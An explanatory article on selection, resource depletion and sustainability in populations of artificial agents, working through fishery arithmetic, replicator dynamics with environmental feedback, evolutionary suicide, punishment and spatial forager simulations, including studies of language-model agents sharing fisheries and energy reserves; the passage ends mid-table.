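# Selection, resource depletion and sustainability in populations of artificial agents

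## Shared resources, selection and what counts as sustainable

A common-pool resource is a stock that many users can draw on, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fisheries, groundwater basins and grazing land are the standard cases. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) that users of such a resource cannot easily exclude one another. No single user can therefore protect the stock by holding back. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues also mention pools of computing capacity and energy reserves that several AI agents draw on over time.

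In a tragedy of the commons, users deplete a shared resource because each one keeps the gain from taking more while all of them share the loss. The ecologist Hardin (1968), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, pictured a herdsman on an open pasture who keeps all the proceeds of one more animal but bears only a fraction of the overgrazing it causes. He therefore adds the animal, and every other herdsman does the same. Hardin's remedy was coercion that the users agree to impose on themselves. In a later entry for Econlib, an online economics library, he limited his claim of inevitable ruin to unmanaged commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed from field cases that communities often manage their commons through monitoring, penalties that start low and rise, and rules that the users make themselves.

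Hardin's herdsmen calculate, and so may artificial agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions. But a population of agents can also change without any calculation, through selection, in which some variants are copied more often than others and the mix of behaviours shifts. When the variants that take most from a shared stock are also the ones that multiply, selection favours behaviour that threatens the stock, and the population may end in restraint, cycles or collapse.

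### Regrowth and its limit

The usual model of a stock that renews itself is logistic growth:

growth per round = rS(1 − S/K)

S is the present stock, K is the capacity (the most the environment can hold) and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. A fishery adds few fish when it is nearly empty, because few are left to breed, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room. Growth peaks at half of capacity, where it equals rK/4. This is the largest harvest that can be repeated every round, known in fisheries science as the maximum sustainable yield.

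If K = 100 and r = 0.4, the fishery grows by 3.6 units at a stock of 10, by 10 units at a stock of 50, and by 3.6 units at a stock of 90. The limit is therefore 10 units a round, or 0.5 for each of 20 agents.

Suppose they take 5% more, 10.5 units in all each round, starting from a stock of 50. In the first round the stock falls by half a unit. For the first twenty rounds the fishery looks only a little thin, with about 45 units left after ten rounds and about 37 after twenty. But each unit lost also lowers the next round's growth, so the gap between catch and growth widens. Fewer than 12 units remain after thirty rounds, and the stock runs out in round 32.

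If the stock starts too low, even a harvest below the limit can cause collapse, which is a fall to a level from which the stock does not recover within the run. With a steady take of 9 units, growth matches the harvest at two stock levels, about 66 and about 34. A stock that starts above 34 moves towards 66 and stays there, while one that starts below 34 shrinks to nothing. At a take of exactly 10, the two levels merge at 50, so if one bad season pushes the stock below 50, it keeps shrinking for as long as the harvest stays the same.

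Not every simulation uses the logistic rule. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds on GovSim, a fishing simulation for language-model agents. The fish left after each harvest double, up to a capacity of 100 in the standard setting, so a full lake can yield 50 units every round. Perolat and colleagues use apples on a map, which regrow faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. If the agents strip a patch, nothing regrows there until the game resets. A harvest that is safe in one of these simulations may be ruinous in another, but in all of them the future supply depends on what the agents leave behind.

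### What selection adds

Call an agent restrained if it takes no more than its share of what can regrow, and greedy if it takes more. In the fishery above, the restrained take 0.5 units a round. Let a greedy agent take 1.0, let each agent leave offspring in proportion to its intake, and hold the population at 20. If p is the greedy share in one generation, the share in the next is

2p / (1 + p)

Under this formula, the ratio of greedy to restrained agents doubles every generation. If one agent in twenty is greedy at first (5%), the greedy share rises to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and 46% over the next four generations.

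The total harvest is 10(1 + p), so that first greedy agent raises it to 10.5, the level that emptied the fishery in 32 rounds. With selection, the fishery empties sooner. If a generation lasts one round and the stock starts at 50, the stock is still about 44 when the greedy share reaches 46%, too small a drop to notice, and it is empty four or five rounds later, in round nine.

Scarcity does not correct this in the example, even though a dwindling stock hurts greedy agents too. If shortage cuts every agent's intake by the same proportion, a greedy agent still eats twice as much as a restrained one and leaves twice as many offspring. Selection depends on the relative difference between agents, which a proportional loss does not change. The fish that a restrained agent leaves in the water are equally available to it and its greedy neighbours.

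In a section of his essay headed "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating", Hardin argued that if a society appeals to people to limit themselves, those who respond leave fewer successors than those who do not, and the response dies out. He added that it makes no difference whether the attitude passes through genes or through teaching, which is why the argument also applies to software. The argument depends on two things Hardin assumed, that the attitude is passed on somehow and that restraint leads to fewer successors.

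*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* presents a mathematical model in which selection can drive a population of microbes extinct. Cooperators in a culture vessel make an enzyme that turns raw nutrient into food, and cheaters eat the food without making the enzyme. Cooperators can persist on their own. Once cheaters appear, even in extremely low numbers, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters always falls, until too little enzyme remains and both die out. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, in which a trait spreads because it benefits the individuals carrying it but drives the whole population extinct. The cheaters here fail to supply a shared good rather than overharvest one, but in both cases the trait spreads because its carriers do better than others in the population.

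For the greedy type to be stopped before the stock is gone, something in the example has to change. Depletion might change which behaviour is more successful, for instance if large catches take more effort when fish are scarce. This loop between behaviour and resource is called environmental feedback. Greedy agents might live mostly among other greedy agents and so deplete their own patch rather than everyone's. Reproduction might depend less closely on intake. The population might also shrink as food runs short. Ten greedy agents take 10 units between them, exactly what the fishery can replace, so a smaller population of greedy agents could in principle persist. *Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* (2022) starts from the problem that, when regrowth can support the restrained rate of harvest but not the greedy one, as here, the conditions for averting the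 tragedy are not obvious in advance.

### Four ways in which behaviour can change

The example assumed that offspring inherit their parents' appetite. In studies of artificial agents, harvesting can also change in at least three other ways, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The simplest case is selection on inherited traits. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) follows the biologist Richard Lewontin in listing three requirements: variation between individuals, heredity, and differential propagation, which means that some variants leave more copies than others. The trait can be a number, the weights of a neural network or a piece of text. In that experiment it is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives. The population starts as 20 agents whose prompts are mutated copies of one original. The agents do not need to know that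 selection is happening.

Imitating successful agents is also a form of selection, although no agent is born or dies. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who each run an AI assistant. A user compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer and copies the peer's choice of model and general instructions with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the peer's lead in payoff and β sets how strongly that lead affects copying. The study sets β = 1, so a user copies an equally successful peer half the time, a peer one unit ahead 73% of the time and a peer two units ahead 88% of the time. Variants with higher payoffs therefore spread. Hardin's Econlib entry describes much the same process among people, in which the selfish gain an advantage and some of the others then give up their restraint because they see that they are losing out.

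Learning from reward happens within a single agent. Each learner in the study by Perolat and colleagues tries actions, records the apples they bring and shifts towards those that brought more. It copies no other agent and leaves no offspring, so this is not selection among agents, even if every learner ends up greedy. Selection also depends on how well agents do relative to each other, whereas a learner compares its own actions. It can therefore, in principle, come to prefer a smaller harvest that leaves more for itself later, even if its neighbours gain more from this restraint than it does.

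There is also no selection when a language model reasons about rules it has been told. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve and described the situation to each copy in words, including a warning that heavy use can reduce later capacity. The model's weights stay fixed during a run, but the description of the reserve that the agents read changes from round to round. The groups kept the reserve healthy as long as demand did not exceed its peak regrowth, and drained it when demand was higher. This is evidence about how these models respond to scarcity, but it cannot show that selection favours greed, because a group of identical copies contains no variants to select among.

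These routes can combine. A language model with an inherited prompt still reasons about what it reads, and a network with evolved weights may also learn during its lifetime. Survival pressure, the risk of dying or being shut down for lack of resources, is easily confused with selection but can occur without it. In the GovSim variant, each agent needs 7 units a round, and one that falls short with no savings left drops out for good. This only shrinks the group, because selection would require copies of the survivors to take the empty places.

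### Measuring whether a run was sustainable

Harvesting is sustainable when it leaves the stock able to regrow, so that both the stock and the population persist. The stock does not need to stay full. In the logistic fishery, a full stock does not grow, and the largest steady harvest comes from a stock at half of capacity.

Researchers measure this in several ways: how long the stock or the population survives, how much stock remains, how much the agents harvest in total, how many agents are alive at the end, and how unequally they share the harvest. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents take the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent takes everything. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track such a system adequately, so they report four: efficiency (total reward), equality, peace (how rarely agents knock one another out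 of play), and what they call sustainability (based on how late in a run the agents collect their rewards).

Four runs of the fishery, each with K = 100, r = 0.4 and a starting stock of 50, show how much the results of the measures can differ. Agents die if they find nothing to eat.

| Run | Stock empty in round | Yield after 5 rounds | Yield after 40 rounds | Stock after 40 rounds | Agents after 40 rounds | Gini coefficient |
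| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 agents take 0.5 each | never | 50 | 400 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 agents try to take 1.0 each | 5 | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 agents take 0.5 each | never | 12.5 | 100 | 93 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 agent takes 5.25, 19 take 0.25 each | never | 50 | 400 | 50 | 20 | 0.48 |

The all-greedy run has the highest yield of the four when counted only through round five. It also has perfect equality throughout. The run with five agents has by far the healthiest stock, but it feeds only a quarter of the population. If the other fifteen agents starved, judging the run by its remaining stock would be misleading. The first and last runs differ only in how the catch is divided.

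The length of a run matters as much as the choice of measure. In the scarcest setting of their main experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave the agents a reserve that could replenish at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours a round, while demand was 11. The mean reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7 of 24, but service hardly suffered at first. Agents had to buy energy from the utility grid when their own batteries and the reserve fell short, and depending on the model, 93% to 99% of that energy was bought in the second half of the run. All three models would have passed an evaluation that stopped at round 12 and counted only served demand, even though the reserve was already running out.

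Preserving the stock can conflict with keeping every agent alive. In the harshest setting of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the lake's capacity falls to 56, so it can yield 28 units a round. That is enough for four agents, but five need 35. The group can then keep the fishery only by losing a member, unless it has saved enough outside the lake or finds a way to reduce its needs.

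## What the mathematical models predict

In the fishery with 20 agents, greed spread because a greedy agent ate twice as much as a restrained one, however few fish were left. The outcome could differ if depletion changed which behaviour had the higher payoff. The standard tool for studying this is replicator dynamics, a set of equations in which a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) combines an equation of this kind with one for the state of the resource.

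### Payoffs that depend on the resource

Their model follows two quantities. One is x, the share of agents that are restrained, so the greedy share is 1 − x. The other is n, the state of the resource, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (replete). Agents meet at random in pairs, and what an agent earns depends on its own behaviour, on its partner's and on n. For any given n, four numbers describe the earnings:

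| | Partner is restrained | Partner is greedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrained agent earns | R | S |
| A greedy agent earns | T | P |

A table like this is a payoff matrix. The model has one matrix for a depleted resource, A0, with entries R0, S0, T0 and P0, and one for a replete resource, A1, with entries R1, S1, T1 and P1. Between the two extremes the payoffs are a mixture:

A(n) = (1 − n)A0 + nA1

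At n = 0.25, for example, every payoff is three quarters of its depleted value plus one quarter of its replete value. Two equations then describe how the population and the resource change together:

ε · dx/dt = x(1 − x) · (average payoff of restraint − average payoff of greed)

dn/dt = n(1 − n) · (θx − (1 − x))

In the population equation, the factor x(1 − x) is zero when one of the two types is missing, because selection needs both. The smaller ε is, the faster behaviour changes relative to the resource. In the resource equation, restrained agents improve the resource and greedy agents degrade it, and θ is the strength of the improvement relative to the damage. If θ = 2, one restrained agent makes up for two greedy ones, so the resource improves whenever more than a third of the agents are restrained. In general, it improves when the restrained share is above 1/(1 + θ). The factor n(1 −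 n) only keeps n between 0 and 1.

Weitz and colleagues first use payoffs that make greed the better choice when the resource is replete (R1 = 3, S1 = 0, T1 = 5, P1 = 1) and restraint the better choice when it is depleted (R0 = 5, S0 = 1, T0 = 3, P0 = 0). If the resource starts depleted and most agents are greedy, restraint spreads because a restrained agent earns 1 against a greedy partner, while a greedy agent earns 0. With θ = 2, the resource begins to recover once the restrained share passes a third. When the resource level n rises above one half, greed becomes the better choice and the restrained share starts to fall, but the resource keeps improving until that share drops below a third. The greedy majority then depletes the resource, and when n falls below one half, restraint becomes the better choice and the cycle starts again. With these payoffs the cycle repeats forever, and its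 size depends only on where the system started.

### When the resource lasts, cycles or collapses

Other payoffs give other outcomes, and only four differences between payoffs matter. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, interpret them as incentives to lead or to follow a change in behaviour, which suggests the letters L and F:

| Symbol | Difference | What an agent gains |
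| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | S0 − P0 | by restraint on a depleted resource, when everyone else is greedy |
| F0 | R0 − T0 | by restraint on a depleted resource, when everyone else is restrained |
| L1 | T1 − R1 | by greed on a replete resource, when everyone else is restrained |
| F1 | P1 − S1 | by greed on a replete resource, when everyone else is greedy |

Tilman and colleagues call L1 the incentive to lead a gold rush and L0 the incentive to lead an environmental movement. Weitz and colleagues assume that L1 and F1 are positive, so greed always pays while the resource is plentiful. The open question is what happens when it is scarce. In terms of the four differences, the payoff advantage of restraint over greed is

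g(x, n) = (1 − n)[F0·x + L0(1 − x)] − n[L1·x + F1(1 − x)]

When the resource is nearly gone and almost every agent is greedy, x and n are both close to 0, so g is close to L0. If L0 is negative, the few remaining restrained agents do worse than the greedy ones, their share shrinks further and the resource never recovers. The population ends up in this state even if it starts with a restrained majority and even if F0 is positive. A restrained majority restores the resource, but greedy agents then take over because they do better when the resource is plentiful, and almost no restrained agents are left by the time it runs down again. The 20-agent fishery is an example of this case, since a greedy agent there eats more than a restrained one at every stock level.

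A positive L0 is therefore necessary for the resource to last. It is not sufficient. For the system to come to rest with some resource left, the restrained share must be exactly 1/(1 + θ), so that improvement and damage balance, and the two behaviours must earn the same. Setting g to zero at that share gives the resting level of the resource:

n* = (F0 + θL0) / (F0 + θL0 + L1 + θF1)

This is positive only if F0 + θL0 is positive. If F0 is negative enough to make the sum negative, the resource runs out even though a lone restrained agent does well.

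The resting point must also be stable. Suppose that chance raises the restrained share a little. If this makes restraint pay better than greed, the share rises further and the system moves away from the point. Whether it does depends on how g changes with x, which is

(1 − n)(F0 − L0) + n(F1 − L1)

Putting n* into this expression gives a positive multiple of F0F1 − L0L1. The conditions are then complete:

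| Outcome | Condition (with L1 and F1 positive) |
| --- | --- |
| Collapse | L0 < 0, or L0 > 0 with F0 < −θL0 |
| Sustained resource | L0 > 0, F0 > −θL0 and F0F1 < L0L1 |
| Cycles | L0 > 0 and F0F1 > L0L1 |

Cycles arise when the incentives to follow outweigh the incentives to lead, which happens when F0F1 is greater than L0L1. If restraint is most rewarding once many others are restrained, agents tend to change their behavior together and overshoot in both directions. Weitz and colleagues give an example with L0 = 0.25, F0 = 1.5, L1 = 0.5 and F1 = 0.25. The system cycles because F0F1 is 0.375 and L0L1 is only 0.125. In their second example, L0 = 0.95, F0 = 1.5, L1 = 3 and F1 = 1, so L0L1 is 2.85 and F0F1 is 1.5. With θ = 2, this system spirals in to a third of the agents restrained and a resource level of about 0.40. The loops described above neither grew nor shrank because their payoffs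 lie exactly on the border between the two cases, with both products equal to 2.

When F0F1 is larger, the cycles widen. Weitz and colleagues prove that each swing takes the system closer to its extremes and keeps it there longer, and they call the result an oscillating tragedy of the commons. In the equations, n never reaches zero, and a few restrained agents can always bring the resource back. But a lake holds a whole number of fish, and a swing down to a millionth of capacity could leave none. For a real stock, such a cycle is probably better read as a delayed collapse. Weitz and colleagues note that they assume the environment can recover from near depletion.

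The resource can also collapse when most agents are restrained. In another of their examples, restrained agents repair little (θ = 0.2), so the resource recovers only if more than 83% of the population is restrained. With L0 = 3 and F0 = −1, selection on a depleted resource stops when 75% of agents are restrained, so the resource stays at zero. Raising S0, the payoff of a restrained agent among greedy ones on a depleted resource, from 4 to 9 raises L0 to 8, and the resource then survives at about a fifth of its full level. Weitz and colleagues conclude that averting the tragedy requires an incentive to be restrained while others are not, when the resource is most depleted.

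### A resource that regrows by itself

Fish breed whether or not anyone is restrained, but in the model of Weitz and colleagues the resource changes only through what the agents do. Tilman and colleagues let the stock, here written m, regrow logistically and be harvested at the same time:

dm/dt = rm(1 − m/K) − qm(e_L·x + e_H(1 − x))

Restrained agents harvest with a low effort e_L and greedy agents with a high effort e_H, and q converts effort into the fraction of the stock removed per unit of time. With a carrying capacity of 100 and a growth rate r of 0.4, the stock settles at 75 if all agents are restrained and together remove it at a rate of 0.1. It settles at 25 if all agents are greedy and the rate is 0.3. The catch is 7.5 per unit of time in both cases, because greedy agents apply three times the effort to a stock one third as large.

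The stock therefore ends up between 25 and 75, which Tilman and colleagues rescale so that 25 becomes n = 0 and 75 becomes n = 1. A "depleted" resource in this model still has a stock of 25, because they assume that even an all-greedy population leaves some of the resource. The model can therefore produce steady states or cycles, but not a total collapse.

If nobody gains by being the first to change in either state (L0 and L1 both negative), the population becomes entirely restrained or entirely greedy, depending on where it started. If both are positive, neither uniform population is stable, and the system either settles on a mixture or cycles. Cycling again requires F0F1 > L0L1, but the environment must also respond slowly enough compared with the change in behaviour. In one example, with L0 = 1, F0 = 3, L1 = 2 and F1 = 1, a fast environment leads to a steady mixture and a slow one to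 a lasting cycle. This example uses the version of the model for a decaying resource, such as a pollutant. The critical relative speed works out from the equations at about 0.065, so the environment must respond roughly fifteen times more slowly than behaviour for the cycle to last. The delay matters because agents react to a stock that still reflects the population's earlier behaviour.

Weitz and colleagues had found that the speed of feedback makes no difference to whether the system cycles. Tilman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the lack of regrowth in the earlier model. In their more general model, different parts of the environment switch state at different shares of restrained agents. Speed matters in this model except in the limit where every part switches at the same share, which recovers the earlier result. Fast feedback also stabilizes the system in two other models.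 In Wang and Fu's model of group projects, described in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback* (2020), cooperation persists only if rewards adjust quickly enough. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) reports that oscillations give way to a steady state once local resources update fast enough.

Tilman and colleagues also work through ordinary harvesting, where an agent's profit is

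profit = effort × (p·q·m − w)

with p the price of the catch and w the cost of a unit of effort. More effort pays when the stock is above w/(pq) and loses money when it is below. This is a natural source of restraint, because scarcity makes greed expensive. One might expect boom and bust, but the authors prove that this simple case never cycles. The gain from changing behaviour does not depend on what others do, so L0 = F0 and L1 = F1, and the two products are equal. Where profits are positive at the restrained stock and negative at the greedy one, the only outcome is a stable mixture.

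If the break-even stock in the numerical example is 40, the population settles with 30% of agents restrained and the stock at 40. At that stock the bracket in the profit formula is zero, so restrained and greedy agents both earn nothing. If the cost of effort were low enough to move the break-even stock below 25, all agents would be greedy. Selection through costs protects the stock only down to the break-even level, which is unrelated to what is best for the group.

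Adding a price that falls as the catch grows to the model does not produce cycles, because the price affects all harvesters alike. Cycles can appear when each way of harvesting becomes more efficient as more agents adopt it, because this increases the gain from following others.

### One restrained population among greedy ones

Agents that share a resource may belong to separate populations with different rules, such as the fishing fleets of neighbouring countries. *Two competing populations with a common environmental resource* (Paarporn and Nelson, 2024) extends the equations of Weitz and colleagues to two populations. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) extends them to one "responsible" population and any number of greedy ones. The responsible population has payoffs that would sustain the resource if no other population used it.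 In the greedy populations, restraint never gives an agent a higher payoff, so all their members end up greedy.

Let θ be the rate at which the responsible population restores the resource when all its members are restrained, α the rate at which it would degrade the resource if all were greedy, and E the total extraction of the greedy populations. If E exceeds θ, the resource collapses whatever the responsible population does. If E is smaller, the resource can survive only with a restrained share in the responsible population of

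x* = (α + E) / (α + θ)

The more outsiders extract, the larger the share of the responsible population that must be restrained. With θ = 1 and α = 0.4, values from one of the paper's simulations, that share is 29% when the population is alone, 64% when outsiders extract 0.5, and 100% when they extract 1.

The payoffs may not support full restraint, in which case the resource collapses at a lower level of outside use. In one of Paarporn and Nelson's examples (θ = 0.75, α = 1, L0 = 3, F0 = −0.5), an agent does better by showing restraint when its neighbours are greedy, but not when they are restrained. Their conditions imply that the resource fails once outsiders take more than 0.5, which is two thirds of what full restraint could restore.

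Vahmian and Paarporn then let an authority at the head of each greedy population choose how much its members extract. Each authority wants to maximise its extraction rate multiplied by the level at which the resource finally settles. The authors find one symmetric equilibrium that leaves the resource alive, meaning a situation in which all authorities choose the same rate and none gains by changing its own. What happens as more greedy populations join depends on F0 in the responsible population:

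| F0 in the responsible population | Resource level as greedy populations are added |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | stays at about 0.28 |
| 0.2 | falls, then settles at about 0.09 |
| −1.0 | falls towards zero |

Restraint by one responsible population can prevent a resource from being destroyed even when many greedy populations use it, provided that each member of the responsible population still benefits from restraint when all the others practise it. The resource stays low, and total extraction approaches the maximum it can sustain. Each greedy population's return shrinks towards zero as the number of greedy populations grows. There are also infinitely many equilibria in which the resource is destroyed, because if the others already extract more than θ in total, no single authority can save it by cutting back.

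The favourable result depends on foresight and isolation. When F0 is high, the best total extraction is exactly θ, and any more makes the resource drop from a positive level to zero. An authority that knows the model can stop at θ. The populations are also isolated from each other, so greedy agents from outside never displace restrained ones. Neither condition holds when greedy and restrained agents reproduce in the same population and no one calculates the long-run result.

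### Evolutionary suicide

All these models track the share of agents using each strategy but not the total number of agents. Even when the resource is fully depleted (n = 0), the agents persist and collect payoffs. If population size can change, evolutionary suicide becomes possible, meaning that selection drives the population to extinction, as with the enzyme-making microbes that lost out to cheaters. A small consumer–resource model shows that overharvesting can have the same result.

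Let m be the stock, measured so that its capacity and its maximum growth rate are both 1, and let N be the number of consumers in suitable units. The trait under selection is appetite, c:

dm/dt = m(1 − m) − cN·m/(m + N)

dN/dt = sN·(c·m/(m + N) − b)

The fraction m/(m + N) measures how much food there is per consumer. It is close to 1 when food is plentiful, so each consumer eats at close to rate c, and close to 0 when there are many consumers and little food. A consumer needs to eat at rate b to replace itself, and s sets how fast the population responds.

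Appetite, c, has a critical value of 1. When consumers far outnumber the stock, m, they together eat close to cm per unit of time, while the stock can regrow by at most m. They can therefore exhaust the resource if c is well above 1, but never if c is below 1.

With b = 0.5 and s = 0.1, stock and consumers balance at m = 1.5 − c and N = 2m(c − 0.5):

| Appetite c | Stock at balance | Consumers at balance | After a small disturbance |
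| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.42 | smooth return |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | smooth return |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.42 | swings that slowly fade |
| 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | swings that grow |
| 1.5 or more | none | none | extinction from any starting point |

The number of consumers peaks at c = 1, where the stock is at half of capacity and grows fastest. As appetite rises further, the stock and the number of consumers both fall. Above about c = 1.23 the balance is unstable, and the swings grow until they either settle into a repeating cycle or end with both stock and consumers at zero. Extinction is possible from about c = 1.05, a lower value than the table suggests. Small disturbances still fade at that level, but a severe enough shortage, with many consumers and very little stock, leads to extinction.

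At c = 1.5 coexistence becomes impossible. To see why, subtract the growth rate of the consumers, divided by s, from the growth rate of the stock. The terms for eating combine, and what remains is

1 + b − c − m

If c is 1.5 or more, this is negative as long as any stock is left. The stock then keeps shrinking relative to the consumers, however the two fluctuate, until both are gone.

When consumers with two different appetites share the same stock, they face the same m and the same total N, so the greedier type grows faster by s·m/(m + N) times the difference in appetite. This advantage is positive whenever the stock is above zero. Among residents with c = 1.2, who eat exactly the 0.5 they need, a mutant with c = 1.3 eats 0.54 and spreads. Once its descendants have taken over, the stock is lower and they too eat exactly 0.5, and a still greedier mutant can spread in the same way. The mutation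 that takes the population past c = 1.5 gives its carriers the same kind of advantage as the earlier ones.

As in the fishery, all individuals share the loss of food equally, so selection gives no sign of the coming extinction. Selection can even look beneficial at first, because the population grows as c rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

The result depends on the assumption that a consumer's needs do not rise with its appetite. If they rose in proportion, as costs rise with effort in the harvesting model of Tilman and colleagues, the greedier type would have no advantage once the stock had fallen to the break-even level, and selection would stop increasing appetite. Whether greed leads to extinction in a simulated or real population may therefore depend on a detail such as how much energy a faster forager burns.

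### Punishment and reward

Punishment changes the payoffs directly. Suppose an institution fines every greedy agent an amount f while the resource is depleted. This lowers T0 and P0 by f and so raises both L0 and F0 by f. If L0 was negative, a fine larger than the shortfall makes it positive and removes the main cause of collapse. In the cycling example of Weitz and colleagues, where L0 = 0.25, F0 = 1.5, L1 = 0.5 and F1 = 0.25, the system settles down once

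(1.5 + f) × 0.25 < (0.25 + f) × 0.5

which means a fine above 1. A smaller fine leaves it cycling. The same fine would do nothing for stability if F1 were at least as large as L1, because raising F0 would then add at least as much to the product that drives the cycles as raising L0 adds to the one that damps them.

Fines can also make the whole population cooperate without saving the resource. Wang and Fu summarise a model by Chen and Szolnoki in which agents harvest a renewable resource and greedy agents face punishment. When the resource can grow only very slowly, it does not recover from depletion, even if the punishment is tough enough to make the population cooperate. This cannot happen in the equations of Weitz and colleagues, because restrained agents there restore the resource themselves, so full compliance always brings it back.

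In the 20-agent fishery, the quota of 0.5 units a round for each agent assumed a growth rate of 0.4. If the true growth rate is 0.3, the fishery can yield at most 7.5 units a round. Even if every agent keeps to the quota, together they remove 10 units a round, and a stock of 50 is gone in round 13. Penalties for exceeding the quota can't prevent this collapse because no agent exceeds it.

Weak enforcement can also prolong cycles. *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons* models a shared stock with inspection and punishment for overuse. When punishment is low and there is little inspection, oscillations persist for some growth rates. Agents cooperate when the stock is exhausted, then drift back to overuse as it recovers because they risk little by doing so.

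Paarporn and Nelson compared rewards for two kinds of restraint. A bonus for being restrained among restrained neighbours raises F0, and a bonus for being restrained among greedy neighbours raises L0. The first bonus was far more effective at raising the resource level when an irresponsible population drew on the same resource as heavily as suited it. This is compatible with the importance of L0 in the model of Weitz and colleagues, because a population that has to make up for greedy outsiders must itself be almost entirely restrained. Its members therefore mostly meet restrained partners, and F0 determines whether they stay restrained. In a population on its own, the same bonus can do harm because a large F0 produces cycles.

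Most of these models treat agents as if each encounter were their first. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) models agents that meet the same partner repeatedly. An agent's strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner has cooperated and one for after the partner has not, and selection shifts both in small steps. The paper examines how far rewards and punishments, separately and together, can prevent the tragedy of the commons even where defection dominates when the resource is abundant. It also finds conditions under which strategies and resource settle into stable oscillations.

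### What the equations leave out

The strongest simplification in most of these models is that agents meet at random and all draw on the same pool. Greedy agents therefore suffer no more from the damage they do than restrained agents do. Spatial structure can change this, and it can also change whether a system cycles. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) examines the effect on cycling by modelling individual agents instead of population shares.

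The equations also assume a very large population and ignore chance. Mandal and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for payoffs from random pairing, since a population of a few tens already comes close to the infinite case. It matters more when a strategy is near extinction. A strategy whose share falls to one in a million during a cycle can still recover in the equations, but in a population of 50 it is lost permanently. If the lost strategy is the restrained one, the next recovery of the resource does not happen.

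Most of the models have only two fixed behaviours. Tilman and colleagues note that with more strategies, the four incentives and the relative speed are no longer enough to describe the outcome. A real forager might fit neither type, harvesting heavily when food is dense and lightly when it is sparse. The agents in these models also don't learn during their lives. Behaviour changes only as one strategy replaces another or, in the model of Mandal and colleagues, as mutants take over, so an individual agent cannot change its strategy in response to a shrinking stock.

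Above all, the modeller chooses the payoffs. L0, the gain from restraint when everyone else is greedy and the resource is nearly gone, strongly affects whether a commons survives, and in the two-matrix models the modeller sets its value at the start. In a population that has to find food on a map, that gain depends on how far an agent must travel, how much energy it uses on the way, how quickly an empty patch refills and who else is nearby when it does.

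## Simulations of simple foragers in space

In most of the equations above, all agents draw on one pool of resources. A simulation can instead give each agent a position on a map and let it feed only on what grows nearby. The agents in these models have one or two inherited traits, such as how much they eat or how often they reproduce, and otherwise follow fixed rules.

*A mechanism for the Evolution of Altruism Among Non-kin* (Pepper and Smuts, 2000) used a model of this kind to study restraint in feeding. Foragers eat plants that regrow in patches separated by bare gaps. A restrained forager leaves part of each plant to regrow, while a greedy one eats almost all of it. Offspring inherit their parent's way of feeding.

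Suppose a restrained forager eats a plant down to half its full size, a greedy one eats it down to 1%, and plants regrow logistically at the rate used for the fishery (r = 0.4). In the next round the half-eaten plant grows by 10% of its full size and the stripped plant by only 0.4%, so the stripped plant needs about thirteen rounds to get back to half. Greedy foragers that fill a patch therefore soon have little to eat there, while restrained foragers can keep feeding in theirs.

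Within a single patch, greedy foragers still get more from each plant they find. Restraint can spread only if restrained foragers share patches with each other more often than they would by chance, which biologists call positive assortment. Relatives carry the same traits and often live close together, and according to Pepper, most evolutionary biologists believe that common descent is the only effective general source of assortment. Pepper and Smuts proposed another source, which they also call environmental feedback. It requires only that carriers of the trait affect their surroundings differently than non-carriers do, and that all individuals tend to leave poor places sooner than good ones.

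In a small example of how this sorts a population, half the foragers are restrained and half are greedy, and they start in random pairs, each pair on its own plot. Two restrained foragers keep their plot in good condition and stay. One greedy forager is enough to ruin a plot, so both members of the pair leave, and all the leavers pair up again at random. At first, a restrained forager has a 50% chance of having a restrained partner. This rises to 67% after one round of moving, 75% after two and 80% after three. Over the same rounds, a greedy forager's chance of having a restrained partner falls from 50% to 33%, 25% and 20%. This sorting occurs even though all the foragers follow the same rule about when to leave, none recognises its own kind or prefers one partner to another, and there are no births and therefore no families.

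This mechanism favours restraint most where patches are small and far apart, because greedy foragers that exhaust their own patch then face a long walk without food. Where plants cover the ground without a break, greedy foragers can step from a stripped area straight into one that restrained neighbours have left half eaten. Udiani (2012), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in an Ecological Context*, adapted the model to study feeding restraint and alarm calling, and found that whether such a trait takes over an initially mixed population depends heavily on the spatial structure.

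### Selection within and between patches

Pepper and Smuts (2001), in *Agent-based modeling of multilevel selection*, present feeding restraint as a case study in multilevel selection. This approach treats selection as two processes, competition within groups and differences in growth between groups. An example with two patches of 100 foragers each shows how the two can pull in opposite directions:

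| | First patch | Second patch | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrained foragers at the start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Greedy foragers at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Restrained foragers multiply by | 1.6 | 0.6 | |
| Greedy foragers multiply by | 2.0 | 0.8 | |
| Restrained foragers one generation later | 128 | 12 | 140 |
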